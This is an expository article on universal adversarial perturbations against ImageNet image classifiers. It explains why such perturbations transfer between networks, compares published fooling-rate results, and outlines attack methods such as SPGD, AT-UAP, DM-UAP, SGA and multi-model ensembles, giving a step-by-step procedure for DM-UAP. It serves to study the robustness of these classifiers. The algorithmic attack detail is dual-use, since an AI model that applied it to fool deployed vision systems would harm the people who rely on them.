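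To test this, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million images from Flickr and Google by searching for ImageNet's class names. They trained source models on only about 25,000 of these, roughly 1,000 for each of 25 classes, after removing irrelevant pictures by hand. Ten of the 25 labels are not among ImageNet's 1,000. The source models classified about 80% of held-out images correctly. The team then trained a generator, a network that outputs perturbations, to fool several source models at once. They tested these perturbations on ImageNet-trained copies of ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2, using images from six of the classes.

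For comparison, they repeated the procedure with sources of the same designs that had been trained on ImageNet, like the targets. The figures are the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points:

| Source models | Separate images, 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 57.8 | 3.9 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 10.4 |
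| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1 | 71.9 | 13.8 |

(The paper's text gives 25 classes for the middle column, but its tables give 24.)

Sources that shared ImageNet with the targets did better in all three cases, by an average of 9.4 points. Perturbations from separate images kept about 86% of the effect, so shared training images may help, but transfer doesn't require them.

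These figures are drops in accuracy, not fooling rates. The fooling rate counts every changed label, so it is at least as large as the drop. A drop of 57.1 points means at least 57.1% of the labels changed. The differences in the last column can't be converted this way, and subtracting them from the 2017 transfer rates would be a mistake.

The comparison also changes more than the images, because the ImageNet sources had 1,000 classes instead of about 25 and had learned from about fifty times as many pictures. The number of classes alone can have a large effect. With the first group of source models, all trained on the separate images, the drop rose from 33.6 points with two classes to 40.3 with 14 and 53.9 with the full set. That 20-point rise, without any shared data, is larger than any difference in the table. With the third group, however, 14 classes caused a larger drop than the full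 set, at 61.0 points against 58.1, so there is no steady trend for estimating the effect of 1,000 classes. Sharing the images could therefore account for anything from very little of the advantage to all of it.

Jalwana and colleagues also tried the reverse, computing perturbations on ImageNet models and testing them on models trained on the separate images. With the full set of classes, accuracy fell by 27.3 points for the first group of source models, but by 59.3 and 58.3 points for the other two. Because the results vary this much, it is risky to draw conclusions from a difference of 4 or 10 points.

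Any effect of shared data would raise the transfer rates in the matrices, so it can't be why patterns work less often on unseen networks. If anything, the 32-point gap underestimates what an outside attacker would lose. Even Jalwana and colleagues' test is fairly easy, because their photographs come from searches for ImageNet's class names and so show many of the same kinds of object.

### What a fair matrix would report

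The simplest improvement is to name the exact weights of every network and give its accuracy on clean images. Wang and colleagues recommend the updated torchvision weights for ResNets, but experimenters would also need results on the older weights to compare with work from 2017. They should also rerun older methods on the same copies of the networks instead of quoting published rates. A method can look like an advance simply because its competitors were weak or badly matched. When Wang and colleagues put many attacks through one set of tests, two newer gradient-based methods averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, while an older one averaged 52.7%.

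Each entry in the matrix should give the mean result across several patterns, with its spread, as in Lee and colleagues' work. The matrix should also cover several perturbation budgets and show white-box and transfer rates separately, so that readers can tell a pattern that transfers well from one that is weak everywhere.

The choice of networks needs as much care. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* proposes testing a target with more than two source models, including at least one similar to the target and at least one dissimilar to it. It measures similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond to the same images. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so the paper suggests counting pairs above about 0.55 as similar and those below about 0.35 as dissimilar. Reporting the gap separately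 for similar and dissimilar pairs would make a matrix less sensitive to the number of VGGs in it. Isolating the effect of training data would also require two versions of each source, one trained on the target's images and one on others, with the same design, classes and number of images.

The images should be saved as ordinary files before testing. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test images with decimal colour values, which a normal image file can't hold. The format may matter a great deal. Without compression, Lee and colleagues' pattern from ResNet-152 changed 85.7% of that network's labels and an average of 77.7% on four others. After JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, the rates were 58.6% and 65.4%, so the pattern was now more effective on the other networks than on ResNet-152. Lee and colleagues applied the compression as a defence,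 so everyday JPEG files may have a weaker effect. Even so, a matrix of these rates should include the file format, because the format can reverse the main result.

Wang and colleagues also ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, since many recent attacks gain strength by doing more work per step. Zhang and colleagues report that on VGG-16, plain mini-batch training took 28 minutes and reached an average fooling rate of 60.9%, while DM-UAP took 2 hours and 21 minutes and reached 69.8%. An attacker has to compute each pattern only once, so the extra time matters less for security than for judging methods. A fair comparison would give the faster method the same computing time.

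## First explanation: decision boundaries that are only partly shared

A universal perturbation can exist only if a network's decision boundaries have something in common near different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a small set of directions accounts for much of this common structure in CaffeNet. If separately trained networks share some of these directions but not all, a perturbation computed on one network should also fool the others, but less often.

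### The shortest pushes on CaffeNet

For each image x, let r(x) be the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label. The shortest path to a surface meets it at a right angle, so r(x) is perpendicular to the decision boundary near x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed r(x) for images in the validation set, scaled each vector to length one and used the results as the columns of a matrix.

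The singular values of this matrix show how far the pushes point in common directions. The first singular vector is the direction along which the squared components of the pushes have the largest sum, and the first singular value is the square root of that sum. Each later singular vector is found the same way, among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. For two pushes at right angles to each other, both singular values are 1. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the values are 1.34 and 0.45, and the direction halfway between the pushes accounts for 90% of their combined squared length.

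In the extreme case, a classifier has two classes and a flat boundary, so every push lies along the same line and only one singular value is nonzero. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly compared with those of random directions. Most of the pushes must therefore lie close to a subspace (the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane in a room) with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

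Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tested whether this subspace matters for fooling the network. They drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images that they had not used to find the subspace. All the perturbations below have a straight-line length of 2,000:

| Perturbation on CaffeNet | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Random direction in the whole image space | about 10% |
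| Random direction in the span of the first 100 singular vectors | about 38% |
| Optimised universal perturbation | about 85% |

The subspace clearly matters, but a random direction in it has less than half the effect of the optimised pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore suggested that the subspace is part of the reason universal perturbations exist.

A pattern can fool the network on an image while pointing almost at right angles to the shortest push that would do so. "Universal adversarial perturbations" estimates that random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image, or roughly √d times the shortest push, where d is the number of dimensions. The shortest push is therefore only about 50 long. A pattern of length 2,000 moves an image 50 units towards a boundary if the cosine of the angle between the pattern and the shortest push is 0.025.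 Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, about a tenth of what is needed.

### From flat boundaries to curved ones

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), a theoretical sequel, worked out when such patterns must exist. It appeared at a conference in 2018 as *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations*. One of its two main theorems covers boundaries that are flat near each image, and the other covers boundaries that are curved.

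Both theorems set the length of every shortest push to 1. The flat one assumes that almost every push has a component of at least 1 − η in some subspace of m dimensions. There is then a vector v, of limited length, for which adding or subtracting v changes the label on a share of at least 1 − δ of images:

‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e·m) / (δ(1 − η))

To prove this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues average the fooling rate over random vectors of that length in the subspace. The average is at least 1 − δ, so at least one vector must reach that rate. The length grows with √m, whereas for random noise it grows with √d.

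This result has two weaknesses as an explanation. The theorem lets the attacker choose between v and −v for each image, but a universal perturbation has a fixed sign. If the boundary is flat, a vector that pushes one image across it may push another image away from it. The bound is also loose. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is 999, and the bound for fooling four images in five is about 260 times the shortest push, while the CaffeNet pattern was only about 40 times as long. According to the sequel, m is typically larger than the number of classes in deep networks, which makes the bound even looser.

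The second theorem uses curvature instead. A boundary is positively curved if it bends round towards the image. Suppose that an image is one unit from a boundary that forms a circle of radius 50 around its region. Moving at right angles to the shortest push, the image leaves the region after about 10 units, in either direction. If the boundary were flat, it would never leave. The theorem assumes a subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, a random direction meets a boundary with curvature of at least κ with probability 1 − β or more. There is then a single vector v that changes the label on at least 1 − δ − β of images, with

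‖v‖₂ ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) · (1/κ) + 1/√κ

The theorem makes no assumption about the directions of the shortest pushes, and the sign of v is fixed. When the curvature is larger, a smaller perturbation is enough.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the assumption on LeNet, using CIFAR-10. From 100 images they calculated the directions in which the boundary curves most on average. Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as the 2017 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of shortest pushes fooled it less often. On CaffeNet, a pattern from the 2017 algorithm also pointed in a strongly curved direction, although the algorithm does not select for curvature. This is good evidence that curvature matters within a network, but the quantitative test used only LeNet, a small network.

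### Singular vectors of hidden layers

Another method finds sensitive directions without looking at the decision boundary at all. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, worked with the Jacobian of a hidden layer, J(x), which is the matrix of rates at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each colour value of the image. For a small perturbation v, the layer's output changes by about J(x)v. They looked for the single v that makes this change as large as possible over a batch of images:

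maximise Σ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖_∞ = 10

They mostly set q to 10, so that the largest changes dominate the sum. The full matrix for one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images would take up about 30 terabytes, so they used an iterative method that only needs products of the matrix with a vector. With 64 images and no labels, the method produced the following fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images:

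| Source ↓ / Target → | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | **52%** | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | **60%** | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 38% | **44%** |

The white-box rates average 52.0% and the transfer rates 45.5%, a gap of only 6.5 points. Weak patterns tend to have small gaps, but these patterns also kept 88% of their effect on other networks, compared with 62% in the 2017 matrix. The VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 and ResNet-50 more often than their own patterns did. The best patterns came from layers near the input and looked like dense fields of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that they transfer because image classifiers of every design learn to detect edges. The early layers of these networks thus seem to be sensitive to many of the same directions.

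Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, adapted the method to change only about 5% of the pixels, but by up to the full colour range. They tested it on nine networks, seven convolutional and two of a newer type called transformers. From their tables, the averages are:

| | White-box | Transfer | Gap, in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
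| Sparse patterns, up to the full colour range | 67.3% | 53.6% | 13.8 | 80% |
| Dense patterns, budget of 10 | 32.2% | 21.6% | 10.6 | 67% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the budgets differ so much. The sparse patterns are also too strong for us to apply the argument from small changes with confidence. The dense average includes two transfer rates of about 90% on Inception-v3, whose own dense pattern changed only 27.9% of its labels. Kuvshinova and colleagues cropped or padded patterns to fit networks with other input sizes, which may have affected rates like these. Their results confirm that singular-vector patterns can transfer widely, but are weak evidence about how much the networks' sensitive directions overlap.

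### What partial overlap implies for an unseen network

If the geometric account is right, a pattern transfers to the extent that its direction also lies in the target's sensitive subspace. A two-dimensional example shows how this produces a gap. Suppose network A changes its label when an image moves far enough in either direction along one line, and movement at right angles to that line has no effect. Network B works the same way, but its line is at an angle θ to A's. For both networks, the distance that images must move to change the label is spread evenly between 0 and 12 units. The best pattern of length 10 against A lies along A's line, so it moves every image 10 units along that line and 10·cos θ units along B's.

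| Angle between the lines | Movement along B's line | Fooling rate on A | Fooling rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10.0 | 83% | 83% |
| 30° | 8.7 | 83% | 72% |
| 52° | 6.2 | 83% | 51% |
| 90° | 0 | 83% | 0% |

An angle of 52° gives nearly the same averages as the 2017 matrix, 84.3% and 52.3%. The angle depends on the invented distances, so real networks aren't necessarily 52° apart. But the example shows that a large gap can occur even with considerable overlap.

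It also explains why the gap can shrink as the budget grows. At 52°, a pattern of length 20 moves images 12.3 units along B's line, so it fools both networks on every image. Fooling B at the same rate as A takes 1/cos θ times the budget. The ResNet-50 pattern described earlier needed about 1.7 times the budget to fool Inception-v3 as often as it fooled ResNet-50, which would correspond to an angle of 54° if the two networks were equally easy to fool.

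Some networks are harder to fool than others, so a low transfer rate can come from a robust target as well as from poor alignment. In Kuvshinova and colleagues' experiments with sparse perturbations, EfficientNet-B3's own pattern changed 15.2% of its labels, and the best pattern from another network changed 14.7%. Misalignment is probably not the main reason for this low transfer rate, since the network's own pattern did barely better.

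Real sensitive subspaces have many dimensions, so two networks can share some directions exactly and differ in the rest. If each network had 100 sensitive directions and shared 60 of them, a random pattern from one subspace would keep √0.6, or about 77%, of its length when projected onto the other. A pattern optimised on one network could keep much more or much less, because the optimisation doesn't take into account which directions the other network shares.

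### Measurements of the overlap

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the subspace only for CaffeNet, so their 2017 analysis can't show how much it overlaps with the subspaces of other networks. We also can't use transfer as evidence that other networks have similar directions, because transfer is what we are trying to explain.

The five nearly unrelated patterns for GoogLeNet show that even a single network has many effective directions, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that all networks share one weak direction. The inner products between these patterns were at most about 0.1 in absolute value. Two random directions from a 100-dimensional subspace typically have an inner product of about that size, so the five patterns could all come from a common subspace with a hundred dimensions or more. Networks can then share part of the subspace without sharing the direction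 that the algorithm finds.

In the sequel, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues directly compared the curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN ("Network in Network"), another CIFAR-10 classifier, by measuring the principal angles between them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already chosen. The first few angles were very small, much smaller than those between random subspaces, so the two networks share some directions.

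They also took one direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace and plotted VGG-16's boundary along it for several images. The boundary was positively curved in most of the plots, and from this they concluded that shared curvature explains transfer. But the CaffeNet pattern in the 2017 matrix changed only 39.9% of VGG-16's labels, one of the lowest rates, compared with 93.3% of CaffeNet's own. A gap of 53 points can therefore exist even when the curvature is positive on both networks. To explain the gap, the curvature would have to be weaker on VGG-16 or present on fewer images, and the plots don't measure either.

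Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted shared directions, though for one image at a time. They used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and looked for as many perturbations as possible that were at right angles to each other and each fooled the source model. They then counted how many also fooled the target:

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures: source fooled | Random mixtures: target fooled |
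|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

The overlap is partial in both cases, as the account predicts. The convolutional networks shared only about 15% of the directions, yet random perturbations from the space those directions span kept 79% of their effect. The number of shared directions therefore predicts the transfer rate poorly. This may be because the method builds directions that have only just enough effect on the source, so they do not count as shared if the target's boundary is even slightly farther away.

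Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the two networks' boundaries. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the source network's boundary after 1.64 units on average, and the two boundaries were 0.32 units apart. A perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would therefore typically cross both. But they constructed a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so this closeness depends on the data.

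It is unclear how far these results carry over to ImageNet, which has much larger images and 100 times as many classes. In 2023, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* noted that researchers had rarely studied how the boundaries of different models relate. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* calls mapping the adversarial subspaces "likely infeasible" and instead uses the similarity of the networks' internal responses.

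### Gradient alignment

Gradient alignment is easier to measure. If the losses of two networks have similar gradients for an image, an attack on one network should also work on the other. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes a similar, older explanation of transfer, in which networks behave almost linearly and learn similar functions, so they are sensitive to the same directions. It also considers convolutions themselves as a cause, since they may make networks sensitive to regular wave patterns regardless of the details of training.

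Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested the alignment on ImageNet. For 100 images, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of networks:

| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
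| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues describe the gradients as almost orthogonal and reject the older explanation for ImageNet models. The geometric account can still hold with so little alignment, because a cosine of 0.02 is about eight times the typical size for two random directions, and a long enough perturbation needs little alignment.

Their own attacks on VGG-16 illustrate this. One set of perturbations had a root-mean-square change of about 1.6 per colour value, or a length of about 600. With a cosine of 0.02, these would move an image about 12 units along another network's gradient, well short of the roughly 50 that CaffeNet typically required. They fooled the other four networks on 6% to 16% of images. Perturbations along VGG-16's gradient with a change of about 24 per colour value would move the image about 180 units, and they fooled the same networks on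 80% to 93% of images. These results fit the calculation well, although it is rough because the 50 units come from a different network and the weaker perturbations didn't follow the gradient exactly.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the boundaries of all five networks around one image, in the plane formed by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The boundaries lined up closely despite the low cosines. VGG-16's region for the correct label had a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked. A perturbation that lands in the hole fools only VGG-16, which may be why very small perturbations transfer poorly.

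Later measurements also found weak alignment. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the mean cosine similarity was 0.185 among the source models and apparently only 0.024 between source and unseen models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compared ResNet-18 with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and found that their gradients were more similar when both networks were trained on images altered in the same way. The same alterations made the source's gradients less similar to those of targets trained differently. Overlap therefore depends on training as well as design, which could be one reason copies of the same network give different transfer rates.

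These cosines all compare gradients one image at a time, while a universal perturbation exploits what the gradients for many images have in common. That common part could be better aligned between networks than the individual gradients are, because averaging removes what is specific to each image. Comparing the leading singular vectors of two ImageNet networks would be a more direct test, especially if their overlap could predict a matrix of transfer rates.

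The alignment also changes during an attack. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the gradients of source and target models during an attack of many small steps, and found that they could increasingly diverge after the first few. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues shows a similar pattern in error rates. A single large gradient step computed on ResNet-50 produced error rates of 49.2% on that network and 54.6% on VGG-16. Ten smaller steps within the same budget raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%. Those perturbations were tailored to single images, but the result is still a problem for any explanation based only on a fixed angle between two networks. If that angle were all that mattered, a better attack on the source should also have been a better attack on the target.

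## Second explanation: overfitting to the training model

An attack can become stronger on its source model and weaker on other networks if its later steps exploit details that only the source has. Similarly, an overfitted classifier learns accidental features of its training images and does worse on new ones. A universal perturbation is fitted to the source model's weights as well as to the training images. The attacker may use 10,000 images but usually only one network, and nothing in the basic computation stops the perturbation from depending on that network's peculiarities.

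### Images and models

Write F(model, images) for the fooling rate of a pattern. The drop from the source on the images used to compute the pattern to a target on new images has two parts:

F(source, used) − F(target, new) = [F(source, used) − F(source, new)] + [F(source, new) − F(target, new)]

The first bracket measures overfitting to the images. The second is the transfer gap for that pair of networks, which includes any overfitting to the model and any difference in how easily the two networks change their labels.

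Overfitting to the images is small once the attacker has a few thousand of them, at most 1.9 percentage points in the 2017 experiments. The gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues, which later papers call SPGD (stochastic projected gradient descent), gave similar results with 5,000 images. With the pattern added, GoogLeNet was 2.6 points less accurate on the images used to compute the pattern than on the validation images, and VGG-16 was 0.6 points more accurate. This slightly understates the overfitting, because without the pattern the two networks were 7.2 and 10.5 points more accurate on the training images.

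With fewer images the problem is more serious. Shafahi and colleagues found that the attack improved considerably once there were more images than classes. Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on VGG-16 from 500 and from 10,000 images and tested all of them on the validation set:

| Method and target | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD on VGG-16 (white-box) | 73.1% | 92.8% |
| SPGD on ResNet-152 | 21.1% | 44.4% |
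| Gap, in points | 52.0 | 48.4 |
| DM-UAP on VGG-16 (white-box) | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| DM-UAP on ResNet-152 | 43.6% | 50.0% |
| Gap, in points | 53.2 | 48.5 |

Using twenty times as many images raised all four rates but narrowed the gap by only about 4 or 5 points. Zhang et al. and Liu et al. both found that the fooling rate stops rising beyond a certain number of images, so collecting more would probably not narrow the gap much further.

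### A stronger attack that transfers worse

The clearest sign of overfitting to the source model comes from AT-UAP, a method that *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced to make the universal pattern dominate the image more strongly. For each training image, AT-UAP first finds a nearby version on which the source model's loss is lower, so the model is more confident in the image's label. It then updates the pattern to raise the loss on these adjusted images, so the pattern is trained under harder conditions than in SPGD.

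Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on VGG-16 with 10,000 images. Switching from SPGD to AT-UAP raised the white-box fooling rate on validation images from 92.8% to 96.7% but lowered the rate on ResNet-152 from 44.4% to 35.0%. If AT-UAP had simply produced a stronger or weaker pattern, both rates should have moved in the same direction.

The effect isn't general, though. AT-UAP raised the white-box rate for all five source models and 13 of the 20 transfer rates, including all eight from GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The seven that fell all came from AlexNet, VGG-16 or VGG-19. The VGG-19 result was much like the VGG-16 one. Its white-box rate rose from 92.9% to 95.5%, while its transfer rate to ResNet-152 fell from 45.4% to 40.1%.

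There is also some doubt about the size of the fall. The original AT-UAP results, which Liu and colleagues quote, give 97.5% on VGG-16 and 47.2% on ResNet-152. On these numbers, AT-UAP transferred slightly better to ResNet-152 than SPGD, for which Liu and colleagues measured 44.8%. But their own experiments contain a milder case of the same symptom. Adding momentum to SPGD, so that each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, raised the white-box rate on VGG-16 from 93.5% to 97.4% but lowered the rate on ResNet-152 from 44.8% to 43.5%. The rate on GoogLeNet rose from 45.0% to 49.2%, so again only some targets showed the problem.

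Medical imaging provides stronger evidence. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked large networks that turn microscope images of tissue into features, which simpler classifiers then use for tasks such as recognising cancer. While computing the pattern, they randomly masked parts of the input and switched off parts of the network's attention, which combines information from different parts of the image. Without these two measures, the pattern did more damage to the source model and less to other models. They concluded that this version of the pattern had overfitted to how the source model's attention works.

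They also varied the step size. Each increase strengthened the attack on the source model, but the attack on the other models was strongest at an intermediate step size. Classifiers that overfit behave similarly, since their accuracy on the training images keeps improving after their accuracy on new images has started to fall. The networks in this experiment differ a lot from VGG-16 and ResNet-152 in design and training, so we can't infer from this result how large the effect is on ImageNet.

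### Varying the weights with DM-UAP

Zhang and colleagues designed DM-UAP to reduce this dependence on one set of weights. They reasoned that a pattern that works on many slightly different versions of a network is more likely to work on unseen networks too. Write θ for the source's weights and yᵢ for the label it gives to the clean image xᵢ. DM-UAP aims to

maximise over v: (1/n) Σᵢ loss(θᵢ*, xᵢ* + v, yᵢ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

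where θᵢ* and xᵢ* are the weights and image that

minimise loss(θ′, x′, yᵢ), subject to ‖θ′ − θ‖₂ ≤ ρ and ‖x′ − xᵢ‖₂ ≤ r

The inner problem is to change the weights and the image slightly so that the network's confidence in its original label is as high as possible. The outer problem is to find a pattern v that changes the label anyway. The limits ρ and r set how far the weights and the image can move. If ρ = 0, only the image moves, as in AT-UAP. If r is also 0, the formula reduces to SPGD.

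An exact solution would need a separate copy of the weights for every image, which would take up too much memory. DM-UAP therefore uses one adjusted copy per mini-batch:

1. Start with a random pattern v inside the budget.
2. At the start of pass t, set the limits to ρₜ = tρ/T and rₜ = tr/T, where T is the number of passes.
3. Take a mini-batch of images and record the original network's labels for them.
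4. Move the weights ten steps in the direction that lowers the loss on the clean images. Each step has length ρₜ/10, so the weights can't leave their neighbourhood.
5. Keep these weights fixed and move each image ten steps in the direction that lowers its loss, projecting it back if it goes further than rₜ.
6. Add v to the adjusted images and compute the gradient of the adjusted network's loss with respect to v.
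7. Move v so as to raise the loss, and clip it to the budget.
8. Restore the original weights and images, and go on to the next mini-batch.

The main experiments used T = 20, ρ = 1 and r = 32, so the limit on the weights grew from 0.05 in the first pass to 1 in the last, and the limit on the images grew from 1.6 to 32. The early passes are easier because the network and images are still close to the originals. In tests with 500 images, widening the neighbourhoods gradually gave higher fooling rates than keeping them at full size throughout.

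Zhang and colleagues also found that adjusting both weights and images worked better than adjusting either alone at every neighbourhood size they tried. Adjusting the weights first and then the images consistently beat making no adjustments, but alternating single steps of each did worse than making none. They reason that the adjusted images may no longer look like natural ones, so the weights should adapt to clean images. They compared these orderings using only white-box rates, so the results don't show which order is best for transfer.

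DM-UAP perturbations trained on VGG-16 fooled that model 98.4% of the time (the white-box rate) and ResNet-152 50.0% of the time. The ResNet-152 rate is 15 points higher than with AT-UAP, and the white-box rate is slightly higher too, as expected from a method that reduces overfitting. Compared with SPGD, however, both rates are about 5.5 points higher, so the gap between them stayed at 48 points.

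A likely reason is that every adjusted network is still a VGG-16 with nearly the same weights. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights close to the original so that the pattern would still work on the original network. The method can make a pattern rely less on details that disappear when the weights change slightly, but it can't do much about details that come from the arrangement of VGG-16's layers, because all the adjusted networks share that arrangement.

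### Gradient aggregation

Stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), the method of Liu and colleagues, changes how the steps are computed and leaves the source's weights unchanged. SPGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which can discard useful information. Suppose one mini-batch gives an entry of the perturbation a gradient of −0.01 and the next gives it 1.00. The two signs cancel, so the entry doesn't change, even though the second gradient is 100 times as large. SGA adds the gradients before taking the sign, so the sum is 0.99 and the entry increases.

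Larger mini-batches would also reduce this problem, but Liu and colleagues argue that they often lead to sharp peaks of the loss. At a sharp peak, a small change in the images or the model lowers the loss a lot, so the pattern no longer works. Small mini-batches give noisier gradients, which help move the search from sharp peaks to flatter ones.

SGA is designed to get both benefits. For each group of 250 images, it takes a series of trial steps on small mini-batches (ten images each for VGG-16) and adds up the gradients. It then discards the trial steps and takes one real step using the sign of the sum. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that kept the trial steps instead of adding up the gradients, with the same number of gradient calculations. Its fooling rates were clearly lower, so SGA's improvement doesn't come from extra computation alone.

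Zhang and colleagues ran SGA alongside the other methods. These are their results for patterns computed on VGG-16 from 10,000 images:

| Method | VGG-16 (white-box) | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 92.8% | 83.2% | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| AT-UAP | 96.7% | 88.1% | 42.4% | 35.0% |
| SGA | 97.8% | 92.4% | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| DM-UAP | 98.4% | 94.1% | 57.2% | 50.0% |

AT-UAP and SGA have similar white-box rates, but SGA is 13 points better on ResNet-152 and 10 points better on GoogLeNet. Transfer therefore depends partly on how a method reaches a high white-box rate. Across all five source models, the average transfer gap was 35.6 points for SPGD, 37.0 for AT-UAP, 33.3 for SGA and 31.6 for DM-UAP.

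### Using several source models

If the trouble is a sample of one network, the obvious remedy is to use more. The usual method is to average the losses of K source models:

maximise over v: (1/K) Σₖ (1/N) Σᵢ lossₖ(xᵢ + v), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

A quirk of one network then contributes only to its own loss, while a feature that all the networks share contributes to every term. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AlexNet and VGG-16 as joint sources:

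| Method and target | VGG-16 alone | AlexNet alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD on GoogLeNet | 43.5% | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| SPGD on ResNet-152 | 44.4% | 36.8% | 42.8% |
| DM-UAP on GoogLeNet | 57.2% | 54.0% | 66.3% |
| DM-UAP on ResNet-152 | 50.0% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

Adding AlexNet to VGG-16 as a training model raised the fooling rate on GoogLeNet by 6.8 points for SPGD and 9.2 for DM-UAP. On ResNet-152, the rate fell by 1.7 points for SPGD and rose by 1.5 for DM-UAP. Even the GoogLeNet gain is doubtful for SPGD, because AlexNet alone did better there than the pair. Only DM-UAP's joint pattern clearly beat both of its single-source patterns on GoogLeNet.

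AT-UAP gained more than either of them. Adding AlexNet raised its rate on GoogLeNet from 42.4% to 56.8% and on ResNet-152 from 35.0% to 46.8%. This supports the overfitting explanation, because the method that seemed to have overfitted most to VGG-16 benefited most from a second network.

The choice of second network matters too. Patterns trained on AlexNet alone work poorly on ResNet-152, so adding AlexNet may do little to capture what ResNet-152 is sensitive to. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference between GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 in their experiments with SPGD. Adding AlexNet to VGG-16 raised the fooling rate from 45.0% to 63.5% on GoogLeNet, but only from 44.8% to 48.4% on ResNet-152.

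When the loss is averaged over several source networks, the search can raise it by concentrating on whichever network is easiest to fool. The joint SPGD pattern of Zhang and colleagues changed 96.5% of VGG-16's labels but only 71.0% of AlexNet's, while a pattern trained on AlexNet alone changed 96.3% of AlexNet's labels. Hayes and Danezis (2017) gave an early example in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, where they trained one attack jointly on VGG-19, ResNet-101 and a DenseNet using CIFAR-10. It produced an error rate of 49.9% on VGG-19, compared with 66.6% for an attack trained on VGG-19 alone and 54.3% for one trained only on the DenseNet. They tested the joint attack only on its three source networks, so their experiment doesn't show whether it transferred better to others.

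Kühne and Tödtli adapted the 2017 algorithm to use GoogLeNet and VGG-16 together and measured the result on a third network, ResNet-152. One version of the algorithm computes a push for both networks on each image, and the other switches between the networks from one image to the next.

| Source | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet alone | 82% | 16% | 16% |
| VGG-16 alone | 60% | 59% | 38% |
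| Both, two pushes per image | 63% | 55% | 36% |
| Both, switching between images | 67% | 61% | 41% |

The switching version beat VGG-16 alone by 3 points on ResNet-152, while the other version did slightly worse than VGG-16 alone. But 3 points is a small difference for an algorithm whose results vary so much between runs. The switching version also did 2 points better on VGG-16 itself, which suggests it may have found a stronger pattern in general.

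Another test mixed two finished patterns, with weight λ on the GoogLeNet pattern and 1 − λ on the VGG-16 pattern. The best value was λ = 0.05, which is nearly the pure VGG-16 pattern and gave the same fooling rates. With λ between 0.1 and 0.4, the mixture fooled each network less often than that network's own pattern did. An equal mixture halves the strength of each pattern, and if the two point in unrelated directions, neither makes up for the other's lost strength. To find a pattern that fools both networks well, the search has to take both into account from the start.

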